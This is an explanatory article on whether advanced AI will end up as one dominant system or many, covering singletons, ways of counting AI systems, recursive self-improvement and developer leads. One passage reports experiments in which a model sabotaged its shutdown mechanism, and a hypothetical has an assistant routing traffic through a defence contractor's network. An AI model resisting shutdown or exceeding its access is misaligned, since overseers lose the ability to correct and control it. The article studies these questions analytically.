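# One dominant AI system or an ecosystem of many agents

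## What counts as one AI system and what counts as many

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) differ over how many systems will hold power once machines outperform people at most work that matters. Some writers expect one system to pull so far ahead that nothing else can check it, while others expect many systems of comparable strength to compete, trade and restrain one another for a long time. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, calls these outcomes unipolar and multipolar. In a unipolar outcome, one superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) shapes the future. In a multipolar outcome, several superintelligences shape it through cooperation or conflict, and none can overrule the rest. The "polarity problem" is to estimate the probability of a unipolar outcome, given that at least one AI system exists that has general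 abilities, plans strategically and seeks power.

Both definitions depend on the phrase "one system", which is ambiguous. A developer can copy a trained AI thousands of times, rent the copies to competing customers, and replace the original a few months later. Whether the result counts as one system or thousands depends on what one is counting and why.

### Models, agents and principals

A base model is the trained network on which everything else runs. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. On its own, a base model turns an input into an output and stops. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through its own sequence of actions, with tools and limited supervision. To make one, a developer wraps the model in a control program, or harness, that runs a loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. *Risks and Controls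 for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this loop in its glossary to distinguish an agent from a prompt or a fixed workflow.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter criteria. A product qualifies only if it can do most of a task without its user, break a broad objective into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), change something outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions across different tasks. Thirty products qualified, and nearly all of them rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Their autonomy still varies a good deal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that designers can set autonomy independently of ability, so a very capable agent may have to stop for approval at every turn.

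The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. An agent is aligned when its goals and conduct fit what its principals, or people in general, want; older texts call such an agent "friendly". What the principal wants can conflict with what people in general want. For example, an agent that helps a bank hide its losses may do exactly what the bank wants, but people outside the bank would not call it aligned.

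### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, and applied it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also control the major features of its domain, including taxation and how territory is divided. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach.

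Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a human mind that has been uploaded to a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. It also covers cases with no ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together make up the singleton. A moral code could also become a singleton if it required followers to favour one another, because once enough people had joined and could detect cheats, the holdouts would gain by joining too. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might stay almost invisible in daily life while it enforced a few background conditions such as security. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global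 coordination problems, of which arms races are the clearest example.

Because of this breadth, a world with billions of competing AI agents can still be a singleton, if something above them sets limits on what any of them may do. A singleton also need not be a unipolar outcome among AI systems. A world government that held a hundred rival AI systems in check would be a singleton, even though none of those systems dominated the others.

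Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He based this partly on a historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. This is weak evidence because a trend can stall before reaching its end point, and Bostrom himself noted that cryptography might stall this one by making strong central control harder. Surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI itself could make such control easier, and a singleton that had these tools might be stable forever.

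A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough to achieve complete world domination, is one route to a singleton. Such a lead does not guarantee a singleton, because its holder might decline to use it. A singleton could also arise without one, through a treaty or converging values. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, cautions that a country that reaches superintelligence a week before its rival does not automatically become supreme. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, and a rival whose AI stays nearly as good is unlikely to lose its standing.

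### Five ways of counting

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a scenario set in 2030. A household's AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the house because one of these AIs had routed the house's connection through a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist. The assistant and its copies could count as eighteen actors or as one, and the law must settle which before it can hold anybody to account.

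There are at least five ways to count AI systems: by base model, running copy, principal, goal, or ability to resist the others.

Base models are the easiest to count, since developers name and version them, and the totals are small. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, counts this way in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He reckons that if one to five companies each have one to three top AIs, in a million copies, then about ten minds decide almost everything. Counting running copies gives enormous but imprecise totals, because a single conversation can jump between chips in different countries, and a service may send one turn to one model and the next turn to another. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), an essay on AI character, argues that even someone who knows which technical processes produced a reply may not know how many AI entities took part.

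Agents can be counted by principal, meaning by whom they act for. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity and compare it to know-your-customer rules for banks. Their "thick" identity sorts AI entities by the goals they pursue, whatever model they run on. They explain why it is needed with the example of twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two. But the law must treat them as one if each is happy as long as either of them prospers, because Anna will then gladly confess to what Betty did.

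The wording of agents' goals is a poor guide to whether they count as one system or many. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. In the same way, two agents instructed to "win this contract for my client" have opposite aims if their clients are competing for the same contract.

Finally, one can count only the systems that no other system could disable or overrule. The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" refer to this count. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack as any action by an AI that permanently disempowers another actor that has not mounted a defence. A system that cannot survive an attack is not counted, however many copies of it were running beforehand.

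*The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025) argues that AI is not one thing because it includes many kinds of technology, which differs somewhat from the senses above. AlphaFold predicts how proteins fold, GraphCast forecasts the weather, and neither is a chatbot. That variety matters for regulation, but we can infer little from it about the distribution of power, because a single owner could hold every kind.

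### One model, two banks and a regulator

In a hypothetical case, two rival banks and the regulator that supervises them all run their agents on the same base model. Rival banks already commonly use the same AI provider. *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Anthropic's customers include the ten largest Fortune 500 banks, and that Barclays alone processes about 120,000 client emails a day with Claude. Rivals have also restricted its use in similar ways. According to *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* (Crosman, 2026), the bank was following Goldman Sachs, which had made a similar move two months earlier. The US Government Accountability Office found that financial regulators also use AI to identify risks and detect possible violations, though most said their staff do not rely on the output alone. The regulator's use of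 the same model as the banks is an assumption of this example.

| Count by | Total in the example | Question for which this count matters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | One | What can fail or vanish for everyone at once? |
| Running copy | Thousands, and never the same for long | How much work can the agents do, and how much computing power do they need? |
| Principal | Three | Who answers for harm, and whose secrets must stay apart? |
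| Goal | Three if the agents take on their principals' aims, fewer if dispositions from training prevail | Will the agents compete, check each other or collude? |
| Ability to resist the others | One at most, since whoever controls the model can withdraw it from all three | Is the outcome unipolar or multipolar? |

The difference between one system and three has practical effects. Staufer and colleagues warn that relying on a few models may create single points of failure, through price changes, outages or a new version that is less safe than the old. *UK financial regulators’ tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* (Figueiredo, 2026) describes a similar case in 2026, when British officials sharpened their warnings after a surprise US export block disrupted access to leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Such a block affects competitors at the same time. A flaw from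 training would also reach both banks and their supervisor, which is the simplest case of correlated failure, where many systems fail in the same way at once.

Whether two agents share a base model is nearly irrelevant to liability. If one bank's agent defrauds a customer, a court needs to know whose agent it was, and another bank's use of the same model doesn't show who gave the order.

### Copies that act as one

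Three principals may not be three independent actors. A developer who had built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the broad competence of a capable person, would have strong reasons to make many copies of it and let them share what they learned. If the copies cooperated well, the group could do far more than any member, and it might then make sense to treat the group as one actor, a "collective AGI". The precedent is how humans, rather than the other apes, gained control of the planet. No individual was clever enough to do this alone, and it took millions of people working together through culture that built up over generations.

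A collective of AI agents differs from one machine with many parts. Each member is generally intelligent, so it can take over another's job, and no single training process has fitted the members together like the modules of a network. The members are therefore less closely integrated, but the group can reorganise itself more easily. It is unclear whether a collective would pursue goals more or less single-mindedly than one AI of equal ability. Members with different goals may work against each other, or competition among them may push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour.

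One rough test for doubtful cases is to imagine cutting every cable between two groups of computers. If each group would keep pursuing a goal, that is a reason to count them as two systems. The test is not enough to settle the question for copies, because both groups may pursue the same goal.

Direct evidence on how models treat their copies is scarce. Arbel and colleagues point to experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. They may be right, but the added sentence also made shutdown sound final, and that alone could explain the increase. The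 question matters for the regulator in the example because its agents will check the banks' agents properly only if they do not treat them as part of the same enterprise.

### A few rivals or a vast population

Even when the systems are separate, "many" covers two different situations. In one, a handful of powerful AI systems are in a more or less stable balance. Each is large enough for its choices to change the others' prospects, so each has reason to watch, threaten and bargain with the others. Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, suits this situation, and a single alliance or merger could decide the outcome.

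The other world has a vast population of AI systems, none of which matters much by itself. Each agent responds more to prices and general conditions than to any particular rival. Economics and evolutionary theory are the better tools for studying this world, and the important facts are which kinds of agent spread, how fast they copy themselves, and how energy or computing power limits their number. Good intentions in a typical agent are less reassuring here, because agents with other intentions may multiply faster. The border between the two worlds is not sharp, and a market of thirty systems may behave like either.

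The two can also exist in layers, with a vast population of agents running on a few base models, as they roughly do in December 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and no system can overrule the rest. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, come from China and trail by some months. *The Six Challenges of Agentic AI and How to Overcome Them* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Cisco built a personal agent for all 90,000 of its employees, with more than 800 specialised subagents behind it, though it also cites research in which only 5% of enterprises had put an agentic use into production with a meaningful return. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits the supply of AI chips, to work out how many agents future hardware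 could support. It estimates that the computing power produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones, though delays in building data centres could hold some of that hardware back.

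## How a developer's lead grows or shrinks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength, so for one system to dominate, its developer would need to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Most writers who expect this point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, which is then better at AI research. If each improvement comes sooner than the last, a developer that enters this loop a few months early might gain a permanent lead. But a head start of a few months will hardly matter if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

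### The recursive self-improvement loop

The loop begins when a developer runs many copies of a model that can do useful research. The copies propose changes to the network's design, training data or training method, write code to test them, and run the experiments on the developer's chips. Staff or other copies of the model pick out the changes that worked, and the developer trains a successor that includes them. Once the successor passes its tests, it takes over the research. If it proposes better changes, wastes fewer experiments or works faster, the next round brings more progress in the same time.

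Some of these steps are much slower than others. A model can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but a large experiment may run for days or weeks, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months. More chips, buildings and electricity take months or years to obtain, however good the research is. A developer can make some improvements without a training run by rewriting the harness around the model. This is ordinary software work, but nobody knows how much improvement it can bring.

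Developers already run part of this loop. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview of its coding agent, and each person now produces eight times as much code. Code output is a loose measure of research progress, because much of research is deciding what to test. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described GPT-6 Astra as the automated research intern he had been waiting for. The loop will be fully automated only when AI can also do the work of the researchers who supervise such interns.

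### A growth law for the lead

A simple equation shows when the loop favours the leader:

dC/dt = kC^r

Here C is a developer's capability, t is time, and k is a constant that reflects its chips, staff and data. The exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into the speed of improvement. When r = 1, doubling capability doubles the speed, which gives exponential growth. Doubling capability less than doubles the speed when r is below 1 and more than doubles it when r is above 1.

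Suppose two developers follow the same curve, and the second starts three months after the first. The second reaches every level of capability three months later, so its lag time behind the leader is always three months. The size of the capability lead that those three months give the first developer depends on r.

| r | Leader's capability divided by the follower's | Long-run tendency |
|---|---|---|
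| 1/2 | 1.78 after one year, 1.05 after ten years | Shrinks towards 1 |
| 1 | 1.19 throughout, if capability doubles every twelve months | Stays constant |
| 2 | 1.25 a year before the leader's curve becomes infinite, 4 a month before, 31 three days before | Grows without limit |

With r = 1/2, capability grows as the square of the time since the start, and a three-month head start matters less each year. With r = 2, capability in the equation becomes infinite at a definite date. No real system does that, so the equation must stop being accurate before then, and the size of the final gap depends on which physical limit the leader reaches first.

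At r = 1, the leader's capability is 2^(lead/doubling time) times its rival's. With a three-month lead, that ratio is 2^(3/12), or 1.19, if capability doubles every twelve months. It is 1.41 at a six-month doubling time, 2 at three months and 8 at one month. Each figure assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If a developer's own AI kept shortening its doubling time, r would be above 1.

The example gives both developers the same k. If the leader has more chips and therefore a higher k, its advantage grows exponentially even at r = 1. The example also assumes, unrealistically, that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Adding a copying term proportional to the gap between them makes the follower's capability F grow at kF + s(L − F), where L is the leader's capability and s is the rate of copying. The ratio R = L/F then changes at the rate −sR(R − 1), which is negative whenever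 the leader is ahead. At r = 1, any steady copying therefore eventually closes the relative gap if the two developers are otherwise equal. This no longer holds when r is above 1, because the leader's growth rate keeps rising and eventually exceeds what a fixed rate of copying can offset.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over the strength of feedback and the rate of copying well before anyone could measure either. They debated mainly on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local jump in capability, which he called "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a comparison of their predictions, quotes his explanation of the word. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting AI would be "way the hell smarter than anything else around"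 and could soon deliver technology that would take humans decades to develop. "Local" is the part of the claim that matters for polarity, because it means one project would make the jump while the rest of the world did not.

Yudkowsky later drew an argument from human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that took over the planet. If blind natural selection could produce such large gains from small changes, a mind that understands its own design might produce even larger ones.

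Hanson thought that competence consists mostly of content, meaning a huge stock of facts, skills and methods, and only to a small degree of clever architecture. He thought no single project could produce all that content, so AI projects that share it should improve faster than isolated ones, and a secretive project with a head start would fall behind many ordinary projects that trade content. He expected s in the equation above to be large. He pointed to farming and industry, which sped up growth across whole regions without giving the first farm or factory control of the world.

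Developments since 2008 partly support both of them. Language models get much of their ability from an enormous body of human writing and code, which is content in Hanson's sense and which every large developer can collect. But the leading developers do not trade trained networks, and one general method, applied at greater scale, has beaten collections of specialised modules. New content from the loop, such as experimental results and AI-written training data, also stays inside the company that made it, so Hanson's argument weakens as such content accounts for more of the progress.

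### When a small lead can run away

A developer can pull further and further ahead only if its capability doubles in much less time than the length of its lead. Otherwise it completes only one or two doublings before the follower starts on the same ones. Yudkowsky's early view was that a doubling could take seconds to hours, because he expected a digital mind to think at about the speed of a processor's clock, billions of steps a second. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (fragments of words) a second, since each token requires a vast number of processor operations. Training adds a longer delay. If a successor takes three to six months to train, a developer that is three months ahead will be at most one generation ahead.

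Returns to research matter as much as speed, and most of the indirect evidence suggests that they diminish. Under the "scaling laws" for language models, each further fixed cut in prediction error requires multiplying the resources used for training. However, a small cut in error can bring a large gain in what a model can do, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that maintaining a steady rate of progress across the wider economy takes more and more research effort. AI has also kept up its pace of progress while the field's spending and staff grew very quickly, so its steady progress has depended on growing inputs.

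All of this makes a runaway lead less likely as long as developers build AI the way they do now. It would matter much less if models could learn new skills continuously from their own work, as people do, because improving them would no longer require a months-long training run. A close race also leaves the leader little time to use a temporary advantage, for instance by attacking rivals to disable them, before they catch up.

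### The case for a fast loop

The best-known story with a single winner is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of its AI to speed up work on the next. By early 2026, AI has made the company's progress on algorithms about one and a half times as fast. By September 2027 the factor is about fifty, and a shortage of chips for experiments keeps it from going higher. At that speed, a rival three months behind is missing twelve and a half years of progress on algorithms at the normal pace. OpenBrain's AI ends up with most of the say over humanity's future, though it bargains with its Chinese counterpart on the way.

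The research group Forethought tried to estimate the numbers in the growth law, using a standard model from the economics of growth. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into it. Suppose software improves at the proportional rate E^λ × A^(−β), where λ measures how much extra effort adds and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does the research, effort grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for E gives dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β), which is the growth law with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 exactly when λ/β is above 1.

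Researchers can estimate this ratio from history. For the years when people did the research, a steady rate of software progress implies that software grew λ/β times as fast as effort. If effort and software quality both doubled every year, the ratio is 1. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

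A range from 0.4 to 3.6 includes values at which a lead would fade, hold steady or grow explosively. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, researchers at the evaluation group METR, have since written *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven other economists. METR (2026) describes the paper as a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. The models address whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain its own acceleration.

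### What research at Anthropic shows about r

The best direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the figure at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

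The uncertainty is wider than that interval. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR suggests the drop may occur because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot check these conclusions well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

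A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. Capability depends on both software and the computing power used for training. If computing power grows at its old rate, software must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
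2. Software progress depends in turn on research labour and on chips for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, in which progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. With the same chips, labour must then rise by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost must keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

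Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits, but this agreement should carry little weight. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of judging such speed-ups.

The second step is also the most doubtful. Putting the square-root formula into Forethought's model with the number of chips fixed halves the exponent on labour, so λ/β must exceed 2 rather than 1 for the loop to keep accelerating on its own. The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that labour can replace chips moderately well. Whitfill has acknowledged in an online discussion that this is only an example and that the true form is unknown. If chips and labour replace each other less easily than that,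 a company with unlimited AI researchers will eventually have them all waiting for experiments to finish.

If benchmark indices behave roughly like the logarithm of capability, a straight line on the index means r = 1, and a line that steepens as AI improves would be expected if r is above 1. But a single steepening is also consistent with a one-time rise in k, as when a company buys its staff a much better tool and then continues at the new speed. Distinguishing the two requires growth rates over several successive periods, and so far there has been one clear change. Cotra's third step suggests a test. If ideas are getting harder to find, even holding the doubled pace through 2027 without faster growth in chips would show that the feedback is strong. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

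Cotra calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this extrapolation naive. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the present speed-up several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, partly because AI advanced so quickly in fields where a computer can check the answers. He had earlier thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. AI research has many tasks that a computer can check, but it also involves long projects with unclear goals, and METR's estimate covers well-specified work.

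Even a very fast loop doesn't necessarily produce a single winner. OpenAI is using its own models in the same way, and if two companies a few weeks apart both speed up, the value of the leader's head start depends on r and on what leaks between the companies. The 2026 evidence makes rapid progress more likely than it seemed a year ago, but there is much less evidence on whether only one developer will achieve it.

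### How far apart the developers are

The current gap between developers is usually measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Any single benchmark stops being informative within one to three years, as models approach a perfect score, so the index combines more than fifty benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026, beating the previous record of 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point lead amounted to roughly four months of progress.

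About a week later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which tied with Fable 5.2. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the same tie, but places the OpenAI model three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index. The gap was therefore four months if points are converted into time, but about a week if measured by when the rival released its next model. In the r = 1 formula with a one-month doubling time, a one-week lead gives a factor of 1.17 and a four-month lead gives a factor of 16.

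Leads have become shorter, though less so for developers than for individual models. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for 352 days from March 2023, and that none of the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed there for 100 days. The median lead was about seven weeks. These figures probably overstate how often the lead passes from one company to another, because they count any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error or the company has overtaken its own model. OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini had the second and third longest leads, at 98 and 96 days, and one directly followed the other, so OpenAI led for more than six months in 2024 and 2025.

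Open-weight models are further behind. In Epoch's data, the best one in June 2026 was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 152.7 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.4 seven months earlier. The overall leader in June, GPT-5.5 Pro, had 161.3 points. Dividing that 8.6-point gap by the trend of 14 points a year also gives a lag of a little over seven months. The margins of error on these scores are several points wide, so the true lag could be a few months shorter or longer.

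Two models that tie on an index may still differ in usefulness, and both may be unable to run a company's research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Why public gaps mislead

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, while the loop runs on whatever a company has internally. A developer may hold a model back for months of safety tests, or because it costs too much to serve to customers. It may also decide that it can earn more by using its best research model for research than by having it answer the public's questions. This last reason gets stronger as the loop speeds up, so gaps between public models are likely to become a worse guide to the real gaps just when people most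 want to know them.

Two examples from 2026 show how a developer's public models can understate what it is able to build. In early November, Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a quantum computing conjecture that had stood since 2008. Earlier in the year, Anthropic temporarily withdrew Claude Fable and Claude Mythos from all users after the US government intervened, as *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* recounts. Judged by its public models, the company would have appeared to fall back overnight, though it had lost none of its knowledge of how to build them.

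The most widely used version of a model can be weaker than another version its developer has released. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which is less restricted. Comparing companies' public products in those fields would therefore partly measure how cautious each company is, as well as how capable its models are.

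The hidden gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. OpenAI matched Fable 5.2 within about a week, far too soon to have trained a new model in response, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have been nearly finished when Anthropic announced its record. The two companies may have been level all along. This is hard to settle from outside. METR's researchers had unusually good access to Anthropic, but their access to its unreleased models was restricted, and nobody has published a comparable study of Anthropic's rivals. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this in November.

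### What keeps base models in few hands

Few organisations can buy the computing power needed to train a leading base model. Epoch's data include a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, both from 2025. A developer must pay for training before it earns anything from the model, but can then serve each extra customer at a small fraction of that cost. Industries with this cost structure usually have few producers.

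Revenue then pays for the next round. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) estimates that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If such a difference lasted, the faster-growing company could soon outspend the other on chips, though such fast growth rarely lasts long. In the growth law, this is a difference in k, which can widen a lead even if r is exactly 1.

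Chips matter more once AI does the research, because the same hardware that trains models and runs experiments also runs the AI researchers. A company with twice the chips can run about twice as many of them, without having to find and hire people. A small laboratory with less computing power could still attract some human researchers with interesting problems, but it needs money to buy the chips that run AI researchers.

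Computing capacity is also the clearest American advantage over China. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The national gap may be narrower or wider. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research which found that China is also more exposed than the US to disruptions in the chip supply chain, along with trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chips do not determine everything, since Chinese developers would otherwise be much further behind than the seven months by which GLM-5.2 trailed.

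### How capability spreads to followers

This is partly because the second developer to reach a given level can usually do so for less. In Epoch's table, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 149.7 on the index, almost the same as GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh of the computing power used for GPT-5. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, so the true ratio may be quite different, but a drop in computing power fits Stewart's report that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any other transformative technology.

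Developers who are behind pick up ideas from published papers and from researchers who change employers. Seeing that a rival's approach worked also helps them, even without any details, because it shows them which line of research is worth funding.

Distillation lets competitors catch up more directly. A developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers, which passes on some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its parameters. A company that sells access to its model therefore also supplies its competitors with training material. Releasing a model's weights goes further, because anyone can then build on the model without training one from scratch. These channels are modern forms of the content sharing that Hanson had in mind, though in distillation the leader does not share on purpose.

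Leaders can try to close these channels, though this has drawbacks for them. Anthropic had planned to make Claude Fable 5 secretly perform worse for researchers using it to develop competing AI, but dropped the plan after criticism, according to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*. A company that needs revenue to pay for chips cannot easily refuse its most demanding customers, and a hidden limit makes other customers wonder whether it applies to them too. Keeping ideas secret is easier. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

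Automated research may make such secrets last longer. For years, one of the main ways training methods have moved between companies is that researchers have taken jobs with competitors, which copies of a model can't do. If AI does most of the research and few people understand the results in detail, hiring people away will transfer less knowledge, and a rival will have to rediscover the method, infer it from the finished product or steal it. In the equation, s would fall just as r might be rising, and both changes would help the leader.

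## Division of labour among specialised systems

General ability might come from thousands of specialised systems that call on one another, none of which could do most human work alone. A lead in one base model would then matter less, because the strongest AI would be a network with many suppliers. The growth law does not capture this possibility, because it gives each developer a single number for capability, as if general ability had to sit inside one model.

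### General intelligence as a set of services

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made an early and detailed case for this view, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. He started from AI research, which consists of tasks such as choosing a network design, tuning a training run and testing the result. If advances in AI let people automate human tasks one by one, they can automate these research tasks too. Recursive self-improvement then happens across a whole research process, without any single system having to rewrite itself.

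This process produces task-specific services. An excellent translation service may need considerable knowledge of psychology, geophysics and engineering, but it takes in a text, returns a text and stops. It doesn't need the machinery that developed it. On this view, an agent is one more product that customers can order. Drexler saw little reason to build an agent that keeps redesigning itself, because a service that develops new services would already provide whatever such an agent could offer.

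He also sketched how separate services could add up to general ability. Tasks become points in a mathematical space where similar tasks lie close together, and each service covers a patch of that space. A new request then goes through up to four steps:

1. A coordinating system converts the request into a point.
2. It passes the request to a service whose patch covers that point or lies nearby.
3. If the point falls in a gap, a slower service trains a model to fill it.
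4. If that fails, research systems look for a new design, training method or data set.

If a collection of specialised systems can add the skills it lacks, it can learn and apply an indefinitely broad range of skills. Drexler already counts such a collection as general AI, even though no single agent has all the skills.

He revisited the idea four years later, when GPT-4 was available. He still thought it described AI development well. But he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and a single language model could translate, summarise, converse and write code. This significantly weakened his argument that one general agent would be harder to build than many services, and he now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. He also noted that general ability makes specialisation easier, since developers can adapt one model to many jobs through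 further training and instructions. Most specialised agents today are built this way. But like the agents of the two banks and their regulator, specialists adapted from one model add little to the number of independent powers.

### The patchwork hypothesis

A network might also become generally intelligent without anyone planning it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, suggest that AGI may first appear as a group of agents that each fall short of it but have complementary skills. Their example is a request for a financial analysis report:

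1. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits up the request and assigns the parts.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C, a specialist in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

In the example, none of the four agents could produce the report alone. They also need a way to find one another and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think that shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, may matter as much as improvements in the agents.

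The economic argument for specialisation is that a leading model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. This demand supports many specialised agents and software that routes each task to a suitable one. High costs of connecting agents would keep the network sparse and delay any general intelligence, while low costs could let the network grow very quickly.

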